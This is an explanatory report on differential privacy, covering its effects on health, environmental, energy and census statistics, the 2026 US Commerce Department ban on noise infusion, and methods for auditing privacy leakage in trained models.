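Death rates for large groups of neighbourhoods hardly change under added noise. In *Impact of Differential Privacy and Census Tract Data Source*, Krieger, Nethery and colleagues (2021) calculated annual deaths before age 65 per 100,000 residents in Massachusetts for 2008–2012. They sorted census tracts into fifths by a measure of racial and economic segregation and repeated the calculation with three sources of population counts, including the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's continuous sample survey.

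| Population counts | Whole state | Best-off fifth | Worst-off fifth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 census | 166.4 | 103.4 | 260.1 | 156.7 |
| 2010 census with differential privacy | 166.4 | 102.9 | 258.7 | 155.8 |
| American Community Survey | 166.3 | 102.8 | 262.4 | 159.6 |

Privacy noise changed the gap by 0.9 deaths per 100,000, compared with 2.9 from switching to the survey. Results by gender and by race were similarly stable. But each fifth contained more than 200 tracts. If every tract's count were off by five people in a random direction, the total for 200 tracts would be off by only about 70 people out of some 800,000. The study is therefore weak evidence about any one neighbourhood.

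In *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, Li, Coull and colleagues (2023) studied individual census tracts in Massachusetts, where Black residents made up 6.6% of the population and mostly lived around Boston, and Georgia, where they made up 30.5% and lived throughout the state. For each tract, the researchers calculated how many early deaths to expect among Black and white residents, given their numbers and ages, and compared this with the actual number. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how mortality varied with race and poverty.

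With real deaths, the conclusions were the same for every version of the counts. Black mortality was 16% to 17% higher than white mortality in Massachusetts and 8% higher in Georgia, after accounting for poverty. Li and colleagues also simulated 100 sets of deaths in which they knew the true racial gap and treated the original 2010 counts as correct. In Georgia every version performed about as well as the original counts. In Massachusetts the early versions exaggerated the gap:

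| Version of the census system | Total ε | Average overstatement of the racial gap in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 6 | 3.9% |
| May 2020 | 6 | 2.6% |
| August 2022 | 46.24 | 0.2% |

The percentages apply to the logarithm of the death-rate ratio. In the simulation, Black mortality was 49% higher than white mortality, and the 2019 version would make it look about 51.5% higher. This happened because the early versions tended to undercount Black residents in Massachusetts tracts, and a smaller population makes the same number of deaths look like a higher rate. In the school funding calculations, post-processing inflated small counts instead. The census system also forces the counts for small areas to add up to those for larger ones, so its bias can go either way.

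Most of the improvement came from the much larger privacy budget, which Li and colleagues acknowledge substantially weakened the guarantee. At ε = 46.24, the formal limit on privacy loss is practically meaningless.

Singh's results look much worse than those of Li and colleagues or Krieger because Singh looked at individual counties and tracts, including those where a group has few members, while the other two studies estimated patterns across a whole state. The data version doesn't explain the difference, since Singh and Li and colleagues both used the August 2022 data, and Krieger's reassuring result came from the noisiest version. Even with the 2022 version, errors in expected Black deaths in Massachusetts tracts averaged about zero but were spread much more widely than those for white residents.

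Death rates in individual counties show the same problem. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, a review of US health privacy rules, gives two examples. Replacing the older census counts with differentially private ones raises the calculated death rate of Black residents in McCulloch County, Texas, by about 32% and lowers that of Hispanic residents in Clarke County, Virginia, by about 18%. The white rate stays almost the same in both counties, so someone comparing racial groups within either county could draw the wrong conclusion.

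Yet these local rates were already hard to estimate. In the Massachusetts simulations, errors in Black death rates tended to be more than double those in white rates even with the correct population counts. When Li and colleagues simulated a rarer cause of death, privacy noise mattered less because chance variation in the number of deaths had a much larger effect. They studied only two states and two racial groups, and warn that errors may be larger for Native Americans, Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

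Analysts can repair some of the damage by smoothing, a form of post-processing that uses the counts at neighbouring ages to correct an implausible figure. Dyrting, Flaxman and Sharygin (2022) tested this method in *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data*. It suits places where the number of residents changes gradually with age, but it could flatten a real peak, such as the large number of 20-year-olds in a university town.

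### Environmental data on a one-kilometre grid

Adding noise makes figures less accurate, but it sometimes lets the public see figures that would otherwise not be released at all. The Census Bureau's Environmental Impacts Frame combines administrative records and surveys covering the US population with detailed maps of environmental hazards. Access is restricted because the records are confidential. *The Privacy-Protected Gridded Environmental Impacts Frame* (Voorheis, Colmer and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that anyone can use.

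The Census Bureau's *Gridded Environmental Impacts Frame (Gridded EIF)*, released in February 2025, divides the country into squares of about 1.2 square kilometres. For each square it gives the number of people by age, sex and race, the number in each tenth of the income distribution by race, and exposure to hazards such as air pollution. A researcher can use it to check whether poor Black households live in dirtier air than poor white ones a kilometre away. The figures are not exact, and the Environmental Inequality Lab's *Population Data Explorer* (2025), a public tool built on the grid, carries a warning that some of them may understate the true counts.

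The Bureau publicly describes the grid as "privacy-protected" without naming the method. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The order covers experimental products (Jarosz, Lee and Dick 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*), and the Bureau classes the grid as experimental. Files already published with noise stay available, but if the grid relies on noise, new editions will need another method.

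The replacements would work poorly for a fine grid. A rural square with 30 residents averages three people in each tenth of the income distribution, before any split by race. The Bureau could withhold most of those figures or merge squares and income bands, but either would remove the local detail that makes the grid useful. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that Bureau leaders said in August 2026 that the order would not end any product. But the Bureau had not published a full list of affected products by then, and the examples in its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) don't include the grid.

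### Household electricity use

Smart meters record a home's electricity use every few minutes or hourly, and these readings can reveal when people sleep, go out or run appliances. Energy companies want the data to predict demand, because they pay for the power needed to make up for forecast errors. In Germany in 2017, this power cost about €50 per megawatt-hour on average, but the price once stayed above €20,000 for half an hour.

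In *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Eibl, Grassal and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of whether differentially private data could improve these forecasts. They used 38,070 hourly readings from each of 20 zones in the United States, taken from a 2012 forecasting competition. A company can forecast its region's demand directly from the regional total, which it already knows, or it can forecast each zone separately and add up the results, which requires data from the zones. The researchers added Laplace noise to every zone's hourly total and compared the average error of the summed forecasts with that of the direct forecast. They did this with the competition's linear regression benchmark and its two best entries, by CountingLab and Lloyd.

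| Scale of the noise | Benchmark | CountingLab | Lloyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% better | 1.5% worse | 16.8% worse |
| 10 megawatts | 8.0% better | 17.6% worse | 10.5% worse |
| 56 megawatts | 5.9% better | 433% worse | 6.5% worse |
| 100 megawatts | 3.1% better | 1,085% worse | 2.8% worse |

The benchmark tolerated noise of 56 megawatts even though the smallest zone used less than 0.6 megawatts on average. It uses all the readings to estimate 313 numbers per zone, or about 120 readings for each number, which averages out much of the noise. CountingLab's method splits the data among 3,840 small models and has only about 22 readings for each number it estimates.

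The privacy protection at 56 megawatts was strong for a household whose hourly demand never exceeds 15.36 kilowatts, the highest in a separate dataset of metered homes. Adding up the losses from 38,070 releases gives ε = 10.4, but a tighter calculation that allows a tiny δ gives ε = 0.32. At ε = 0.32, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that the household is in the data could become 58% sure. German homes can draw up to 48 kilowatts, and for a home at that limit the attacker could become 74% sure.

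However, the gain was small, and only the benchmark achieved it. CountingLab and Lloyd had both beaten the benchmark in the competition, and their methods worked better without the zone data. An energy company might therefore improve its forecasts more by changing its method than by collecting private data from households.

Bills are harder to protect because each concerns a single home. Hale, Barooah and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Smart Metering*, had each meter add noise to its own readings, as in the local model, and tested this on five-minute data from 300 homes at ε = 0.69. The noise in a single reading often exceeded the home's highest demand of the day, but over a month the typical billing error was only about 16 kilowatt-hours, or $2. Among 250 customers, the largest overcharge would be about $5.60. The 300 homes' total demand stayed fairly accurate.

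Those costs are low partly because the guarantee covers only changes in a home's readings that total 1 kilowatt or less over the month. An oven that draws 2 kilowatts for an hour changes 12 readings by 2 kilowatts each, for a total of 24 kilowatts, so ε for that hour of cooking is about 17. Hiding it at the original ε would take 24 times as much noise, and the largest error in any customer's bill would be about $134.

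Grid planners also need to know peak demand, and noise tends to raise the highest reading. Hale and colleagues left the effect of noise on peak estimates for later work. For 300 homes, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 35 kilowatts, and the largest error in a month of five-minute readings would be around 135 kilowatts. The error in the peak would usually be smaller, because the largest error is unlikely to occur when demand is highest.

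In 2025 Li, Huo and colleagues proposed a scheme to reduce the accuracy loss in smart-meter data, because existing methods could leave the grid operator with unusable data. The scheme combines two ways of altering the data and adjusts how it generates the noise. The same year Ou used differential privacy in predicting the carbon footprint of products when manufacturers won't share their production data. At ε = 15, a very weak guarantee, the model explained 96% of the variation in footprints in public test data, about as well as models without differential privacy.

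## The 2020 US census and the 2026 ban on added noise

The 2020 census is the largest use of differential privacy so far. The Census Bureau added noise to its counts of 331 million people because its researchers had found that the older protections no longer worked. States drew their voting districts from the noisy counts. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, cited accuracy when it banned the method from new publications, along with every other technique that adds random changes to data.

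The Census Bureau could not choose accuracy alone, because federal law makes it a crime to publish figures that identify a person's census answers. It also has to publish counts for about eight million census blocks, the smallest areas on its maps, and many have only a few dozen residents.

### The attack on the 2010 tables

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau protected census records mainly by swapping households between places, and it kept the number of swaps secret.

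After the 2010 census, the Bureau's researchers tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. Like Dinur and Nissim's attacker, they looked for records that fit every published figure. Suppose a block has one male and one female resident, one of them under 18 and the other over 65, and no women over 65. The residents must then be a girl and a man over 65. Larger blocks allow more combinations, but the Bureau had published enough tables to narrow them down. The researchers produced a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 309 million people. About 46% of the records matched a real person exactly, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year.

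The researchers then searched commercial databases for the names of people with the same block, sex and age. They proposed 138 million identifications, of which 52 million were correct, or about one resident in six. Georgetown University's Center for Children and Families (2026) explains in *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* that this finding led the Bureau to adopt differential privacy.

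Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the experiment had no control group. They invented residents with random ages and sexes, and about half matched someone in their block by chance. When they also gave each invented resident the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% matched someone on all four attributes, close to the Bureau's 46%. They concluded that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches. An attacker would also not know which 86 million of the 138 million proposed names were wrong.

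In 2023 Bureau researchers led by John Abowd, its former chief scientist, responded to this objection with a harder test. With ages grouped into bands, an outsider could verify from 34 published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks the researchers inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, and they were right 95% of the time. Guessing the most common one would be wrong for all of these people. The objection therefore holds for the headline figure of 46%, which includes many people who resemble their neighbours, but not for residents who differ from them.

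The Bureau also compared differential privacy with other remedies. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the Bureau chose the option that kept the statistics most useful while stopping the attack. Abowd's team reported that heavier swapping with similar accuracy still failed to protect people, and that withholding enough figures for even partial protection made the data useless for drawing districts.

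### A budget from nation to block

The Bureau's system, called the TopDown Algorithm, produces the redistricting counts in three steps:

1. Count the people in every area at six levels, from the nation to the block, by race, ethnicity, voting age and type of housing.
2. Add random noise to the counts. Levels with a larger share of the privacy budget get less noise.
3. Starting with the nation and working down, adjust the noisy counts so that they are whole numbers, none is negative, and smaller areas add up to larger ones.

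The adjustments in the last step keep the guarantee because they are post-processing, but they introduce the biases that distorted the pollution and disease estimates. The Bureau left some figures exact, including the number of housing units in each block and each state's total population, which determines its seats in the House.

In June 2021 the Bureau set ε at 19.61 for the redistricting data, made up of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units, with a δ of one in ten billion. It divided the budget for people as follows:

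| Level | Share of the budget for people |
|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% |
| States | 35.1% |
| Counties | 10.9% |
| Tracts | 16.8% |
| Groups of blocks | 30.6% |
| Blocks | 4.0% |

These are shares of a related measure of privacy loss, which the Bureau used for its accounting because ε doesn't divide as neatly. The Bureau drew the groups of blocks to fit towns and other places that matter to users, and gave them a large share so that figures for those places would be accurate. Single blocks got little, and the Bureau advised people to combine them. When someone adds up many blocks, errors partly cancel, and the more accurate counts for larger areas limit the error in the total.

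An ε of 17.14 gives almost no formal protection. It allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of 28 million, enough to turn a 1% suspicion into virtual certainty. The provable limit is tighter for some secrets than for others. Moving a person to another block in the same group changes only the block counts, which received 4% of the budget, equivalent to an ε of about 3. An attacker who thought someone was equally likely to live in either of two such blocks could become at most about 95% sure.

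The Bureau raised the total ε from 6 in the 2019 trial to 12.2 in April 2021 and 19.61 in the final version. It did so to reduce errors that demographers, local officials and other data users had complained about between versions. These increases weakened the formal privacy guarantee years before the 2026 ban on added noise.

### Voting districts and lawsuits

Kenny and colleagues, who later found the new system about as accurate as swapping, tested it in a 2021 *Science Advances* article by simulating voting districts in several states with the April 2021 trial data. The system tended to undercount precincts that were mixed by race or party, because its adjustments favour an area's largest group. Districts are made of precincts, so these errors could help or hurt a party or racial group in ways that are hard to predict.

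They also warned of likely violations of "one person, one vote". Courts require congressional districts within a state to have nearly equal populations, and in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey map whose districts differed by 0.7%. Swapping had left the total population of each block unchanged, so errors in those totals were a new problem for mapmakers.

A study of Texas by Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues was more reassuring. It found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerably equal populations and that lawyers could still detect racially polarised voting. The Bureau also used a higher ε for the final data than for the version that Kenny and colleagues tested, which reduced the errors. Kenny and colleagues' findings are therefore a better guide to the risks of strict budgets and post-processing than to the quality of the final data. The count was also inexact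 before the Bureau added noise. The Bureau estimates that it missed a net 1.9% of Texans in 2020, or nearly 15,000 people in a congressional district of average size.

Kenny and colleagues also predicted voters' race from their surnames and neighbourhoods, and the predictions were about as accurate with the noisy counts as with the old ones. They took this as a sign that the noise protected people poorly. Cynthia Dwork and other privacy researchers replied that such predictions were ordinary statistical inference. As with the smoker and his insurer, the prediction works just as well for someone who never returned a census form.

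In March 2021 Alabama sued the Department of Commerce and the Bureau to block the new system. That June a three-judge court refused, partly because the Bureau had not yet published the data and any harm was speculative. Alabama later dropped the case, and states drew their districts with the noisy counts.

The conservative legal group America First Legal brought another case in September 2025. According to Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026), the group alleged that differential privacy and a method for estimating missing residents of group housing had cost Florida two seats in Congress. Differential privacy could not have cost Florida seats, because the Bureau added no noise to the state totals. A three-judge panel dismissed the suit in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had waited too long, and Puresource News reports that the group refiled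 it. In *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, government lawyers opposed a ruling for the plaintiffs on behalf of the Department, which has now banned one of the methods they challenged.

### What the order bans

Department of Commerce order DAO 216-26 took effect on 4 June 2026. Among statistical agencies, it applies only to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It bans noise entirely, which Brookings' *What's the noise?* understates by describing the directive as "restricting" noise. The order makes coarsening the preferred protection for every statistical product and permits suppression only as "a last resort", where coarsening is illegal or would make a product largely useless.

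The Department defined noise as random values added to entries in a dataset but did not list the banned techniques. The Census Bureau settled the details in July. Drawing on accounts by Hart and by Jarosz and colleagues, the main methods now stand as follows:

| Method | What the agency does | Status at the Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Rounds figures, merges areas or categories, publishes ranges | Preferred |
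| Suppression | Withholds figures | Last resort |
| Random rounding | Rounds 12 to 10 or 15 by chance | Allowed with approval, but not for the 2030 census |
| Differential privacy | Adds calibrated random amounts | Banned |
| Swapping | Exchanges details between records | Banned |
| Synthetic data | Publishes artificial records modelled on real ones | Banned as a product's final protection, allowed for uses such as testing code |

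Random rounding differs little from adding noise. If an agency rounds 12 to 10 with 60% probability and to 15 with 40% probability, the average is still 12, but the published figure is randomly off by 2 or 3. Jarosz and colleagues report that the Bureau accepts such methods because they leave the underlying records intact. Adding noise to a finished count also leaves those records intact.

The order exempts data already published, as well as papers by Bureau staff or outside researchers that carry a disclaimer that the views are their own. It doesn't override any law, so the duty of confidentiality remains. Before each product is released, the agency's director and the Department's lawyers must check which laws apply to it.

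### Accuracy and trust

The Census Bureau says noise led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. According to Hart, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, told statisticians in August that the order means the Bureau will publish "more or less what it's collected". Officials at the same meeting called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality a policy question, which the Department had decided in favour of accuracy.

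Coarsening does have an advantage over noise. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026), an explainer that takes no position on the order, points out that a coarsened figure is true but less detailed, while a suppressed figure is missing rather than altered. If a village has 10 cases of a disease, "fewer than 20" is correct, while a noisy count of 24 is wrong but looks exact. A health officer who doesn't read the technical notes is safer with the range.

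The evidence that noise damaged trust is thin, though. Jarosz and colleagues, who attended the August meeting, say that officials offered anecdotes but no research. Desfontaines instead attributes the anger after 2020 to noise making errors visible. The swapped data had contained errors too, but now demographers had to accept that their figures were inexact. He adds that some users could no longer reconstruct individual records, a practice that demographers had admitted was common.

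Coarsened data is not always more accurate, either. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU), whose vice president is Jarosz, argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that modern methods often beat rounding. A simple comparison supports this for small places. The typical error is about 2.9 when counts are rounded to the nearest 10 and 2.8 with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. But if 100 blocks have three young children each, rounding turns every block's count into zero. A planner who adds up the blocks in a new school's catchment area then finds no children, while one with the noisy counts gets about 300, give or take 28, if nobody has replaced the negative counts with zero. The Bureau could publish a rounded total for the whole town, but not for every area someone may later want to draw.

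Rounding also protects people unevenly. Suppose an attacker knows 14 patients in a clinic's register and wants to know whether a neighbour is the fifteenth. The clinic publishes 10 if the count is 14 and 20 if it is 15, so the rounded figure reveals whether the neighbour is in the register. If the attacker knows 12 patients, the figure is 10 either way and reveals nothing. With noise, the attacker could not be certain in either case. PRB, a population research organisation, notes in its *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* that agencies have generally combined coarsening methods such as rounding with other protections.

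### Breweries in two towns

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork 2026), which other leading researchers in the field also signed, shows how totals for broad categories can reveal one firm's figure. Its example builds on one by the economist Nathan Goldschlag about County Business Patterns, the Bureau's annual count of firms and workers by place and industry. If a county has one brewery, the published number of brewery workers reveals how many people that firm employs. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total and learn the other's.

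Dwork and her co-signers imagine a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend. Each has one brewery and one bottling company. The agency coarsens the data so that every published total covers two firms. Suppose the true numbers of workers are these:

| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Published total for the industry | 32 | 14 | |

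The four totals do not determine any firm's figure. A reader can work out only that the North Bend brewery has between 3 and 17 workers. But the agency might also publish the total for the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company, which is 21. A reader could then add this to the North Bend total and subtract the bottling total: 17 + 21 − 14 = 24. This counts the brewery twice and cancels out the other firms, so the brewery has 12 workers.

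Each total looks harmless on its own, so a clerk who checked the tables one at a time would approve all five. The 2010 tables failed for the same reason on a much larger scale. Rounding the totals to the nearest 5 would not fully solve the problem, because a reader could still work out that the brewery has between 7 and 13 workers.

Suppression would work if the agency withheld the total for publicly owned firms. But it often has to withhold more than the risky figure, because readers can recover a single missing number by subtracting the rest from a total. Quinterno, in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities*, a guide from North Carolina's state government, warns that one gap can lead to a series of others. Noise on the five totals would leave the reader with an uncertain estimate. Repeated releases would still use up the privacy budget, but the agency could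 calculate the privacy loss, whereas under coarsening it has to search for every combination of tables that might reveal a firm.

Dwork and her co-signers conclude that the order will make statistics less useful, weaken privacy protection, or both. Desfontaines and APDU separately reached the same conclusion. All of them favour modern privacy methods, and Dwork and Desfontaines work on differential privacy professionally, but readers can check the brewery example by hand.

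### Effects on the data

The Data Foundation says that dropping noise moves the trade-off into larger areas, fewer figures and missing tables. A table that gives a district's number of poor children as "fewer than 20" contains no false number, but an agency can't use it to apply a cut-off of 10. Hart says the Bureau still has to decide how to treat special tables for formula grants. The Bureau's separate estimates of child poverty, which determine school funding, should continue unchanged.

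The order first affected the American Community Survey. The Bureau usually publishes one-year estimates in mid-September, but on 4 August it announced an indefinite delay while it looked for methods that complied. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the problem. The estimates appeared on 29 October, about six weeks late. They were the first from the survey under the new policy, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that helps people use census data.

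That release was an easy test, because the Census Bureau publishes full one-year estimates only for places with at least 65,000 people and a shorter set for those with at least 20,000. Smaller places depend on the five-year estimates, which usually come out in December. On 4 December the Bureau said it was working towards releasing them in January 2027 and gave no reason for the date. Quinterno reports that 21% of North Carolina's counties have fewer than 20,000 residents and 59% of its towns and cities have no more than 2,500. If coarsening removes detail for these places, officials there have no one-year estimates to use instead.

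The coming five-year file will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. Hart reports that officials expect the first fully compliant file in 2029, while Jarosz and colleagues say the first without noise will be the edition for 2029. The second account fits the dates better, because the first five years without noise are 2025 to 2029, and that file would appear in late 2030 on the usual schedule.

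Business data may lose more. The Bureau has long added noise to County Business Patterns and is now considering alternatives, including giving approved users access to more detail than the public. Abowd expects the ban to affect every table in the series, according to CTData's *Differential Privacy*. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which track local hiring and pay, may lose most of their figures. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* cites a Bureau simulation in which only 10% of the figures now published could appear without noise. These indicators keep their noise for now because about a dozen states that supply the underlying records require it in their agreements. National economic indicators will change little, since most already rely on suppression.

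The largest changes could come in the 2030 census, which the Bureau had planned around differential privacy. The Bureau intends to publish trial data in 2027 and make decisions in 2028 after public comment. The last redistricting file without noise or swapping, from 1980, had less detail on race, no separate count of adults, and block figures for only some areas. Abowd told NPR in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) that coarsening would reduce detail "drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. He designed the banned system, so his forecast is not neutral, but his team had found the same problem when it tested suppression on the 2010 data.

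Officials have promised to keep every product, but a product can still lose the rows that a small county needs. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents. It also notes that ages might appear only in bands of five or ten years, which is too coarse for planning school places. Researchers can apply to use the full records in secure government facilities, but few rural counties have the staff or money to do so.

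### Accuracy as an argument against confidentiality

Dwork and her co-signers see political motives in the order. They quote the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The confidentiality law requires that an individual's status be concealed. A call for accurate local counts can therefore become a demand for data that expose people, and Japanese American internment shows that a government can use small-area data against the people it describes.

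The quotation comes from an outside group and doesn't prove what the Department intended. Cook says the Bureau still reads the confidentiality law as forbidding any publication from which someone could reconstruct and identify individual answers. If the Bureau enforces that rule strictly, the order will reduce the detail in the published tables and leave privacy intact. The danger to privacy comes later, when mapmakers and businesses find the tables too coarse and press the Bureau to release more.

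According to Jarosz and colleagues, leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Dropping the race question would prevent anyone from reconstructing a person's race from the Bureau's tables, but it would also prevent researchers from using those tables to measure racial gaps in pollution exposure or early deaths. Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the Department had enough technical evidence for the order and consulted enough experts.

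Supporters of the order can point out that the Bureau was evasive about ε. Hart told the August meeting that the Bureau had long presented the choice of ε as a technical matter, although it is a decision about how much risk people should bear. But the Bureau published ε, so critics could compare 6 with 19.61 and argue about the difference. Coarsening and suppression have no equivalent figure, and in August the Bureau had not yet explained how it would measure the risk that remains under them.

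## Attacks and audits: what protection the noise buys

The Census Bureau gave up some accuracy after its own researchers rebuilt records from the older tables. Anyone who trains a model with differential privacy makes a similar tradeoff and needs to know how much protection the lost accuracy provides. A mathematical proof gives one measure, ε. Researchers get another by attacking the model and counting how often they succeed. The two measures often differ widely, which is one reason people still argue about whether large values of ε mean anything.

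### What an attack can prove

In a membership inference test, an attacker tries to tell whether a model was trained on a given record. Models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, so a simple attack flags a record as a training example if the model's error on it is low enough. An auditor who knows which records were used for training then calculates the share of training records the attack flagged and the share of other records it flagged. Differential privacy limits the first share to e^ε times the second, plus δ. If an attack flags 30% of the training records and 10% of the others, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1.

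The test gives only a lower limit on leakage because a better attack on the same model might flag more of the training records. The proof covers every possible attacker, including those using methods not yet invented, so it gives an upper limit, which may be too pessimistic. The true leakage lies somewhere between the two. If a test finds more leakage than the proof allows, there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

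In a reconstruction test, the attacker tries to rebuild a training record, and the auditor scores how closely the result resembles the original. This requires much more information than a membership test, because membership is a single yes or no and a medical scan contains millions of bits. A model can therefore resist reconstruction and still reveal who was in the data.

### Medical images at enormous budgets

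Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, asked how much noise it takes to stop reconstruction alone. They used three datasets:

- RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 classes.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the researchers sorted into those that need immediate treatment and those that don't.
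- MSD Liver has 131 CT scans, on which the model has to outline the liver and any tumours.

Most medical AI products approved in the United States were trained on small datasets of fewer than 1,000 examples, according to the study's 2023 preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*.

The researchers trained every model from random weights. The first two score columns show classification performance, where guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100. The last two show how well the model's outline overlaps the true one, also out of 100.

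| ε | RadImageNet | Skin lesions | Liver | Liver tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| 32 (RadImageNet) or 20 (others) | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 5.6 |
| 10^12 (RadImageNet) or 10^9 (others) | 70.8 | 52.0 | 91.2 | 29.7 |
| No privacy | 71.8 | 51.7 | 91.6 | 28.4 |

The tumour model is useless at ε = 20, while at ε = 1 billion there is no statistically significant loss of accuracy on the two smaller datasets.

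Ziller and colleagues then estimated the risk of reconstruction for three attackers. The worst-case attacker already has the images and only has to match the model to the right one. The relaxed attacker lacks the target image but has a perfect reconstruction method, and must only decide whether its output is genuine. Theory gives an upper limit on the success of these two attackers. The realistic attacker knows little about the images except their size, and the researchers ran that attack.

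| ε | Worst-case limit: RadImageNet | Worst-case limit: skin | Worst-case limit: liver | Success of the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.03% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 1.2% | 18% | 0% |
| 32 or 20 | 13% | 22% | 74% | 0% |
| 10^12 or 10^9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| No privacy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The attack assumes that several hospitals train a model together and that the server coordinating them is malicious. The server adds a layer to the front of the network and asks a hospital for the gradient of one image at a time. In the added layer, the gradient for the weights equals the image multiplied by some number, and the gradient for another parameter equals that number. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the exact image. A small amount of noise ruins the division, which is why such a weak setting works. But at ε = 10^15, where the noise is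 smaller still, the attack recovered 39% of the liver scans with an error of at most 10%.

The researchers conclude that training medical models without differential privacy is negligent. This is reasonable, because a little noise barely reduces accuracy and stops a real attack. But the contrast between 100% and 0% exaggerates the effect of noise in ordinary training. When the server used the normal batch of 3,328 images instead of one, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet images even without noise. A hospital that inspected the network would also notice the extra layer.

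Ziller and colleagues also did not test membership inference, which they consider of little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the patient's record. That is fair for a scan locked in a hospital archive, but less convincing for a table of ages, postcodes and diagnoses, since an acquaintance may know most of a patient's row. And if everyone in a dataset has cancer, membership reveals the diagnosis. At ε = 1 billion, e^ε has more than 400 million digits, so the definition of differential privacy sets no meaningful limit on what an attacker can infer.

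The 0% is also a lower limit, like any attack result. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful only if it was more than 80% similar to the original, and they tried only one family of attacks. They acknowledge that future attacks may come closer to the upper limit and warn against taking their results as permission to use any ε. Their guarantees also cover single images rather than patients, and some RadImageNet patients contributed several images.

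### Auditing with one training run

Testing whether a model keeps to its stated ε used to be expensive. An auditor had to train the same model hundreds of times, with and without a particular example, and compare the results. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to do it once:

1. Choose a set of test examples, known as canaries, and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
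2. Train the model.
3. Score each canary by how strongly the model seems to have learned it.
4. Guess "included" for the highest scores and "left out" for the lowest, and make no guess about those in between.
5. Count the correct guesses.

If the training satisfies ε with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1 that is 73%, the same ceiling as for an attacker who starts out 50% sure. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 800 are right. A few of those could be luck, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 1.25. The number of guesses also limits what the audit can detect, and even 1,000 correct guesses out of 1,000 would show only that ε is at least 5.8.

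Steinke and colleagues audited a model that classifies small photographs. The proof guaranteed that ε was at most 4, and the audit showed that it was at least 1.8. The auditor could see the weights at every step of training, which a user of the finished model cannot see. Adding the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

Later researchers have tried to narrow the gap between 1.8 and 4. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) used a stronger membership test, which raised the lower limit up to threefold in some cases. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, also got tighter limits by keeping the strength of the signal from the canaries instead of reducing each one to a yes-or-no guess. The older method of training many models approaches the true ε if the auditor trains enough of them, but *How Well Can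 Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) reports that one-run audits of some algorithms seem to stay below it, however many canaries the auditor uses.

Some published lower limits on leakage were too high. An auditor has to decide how high a canary's score must be before guessing "included". Many auditors tried several cut-offs and reported the one that showed the most leakage, which biased their results upwards. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits with known leakage. Audits that claimed 95% confidence overstated the leakage as much as 19% of the time, when they should have done so at most 5% of the time. A regulator who relied on such an audit could accuse a developer whose software was correct.

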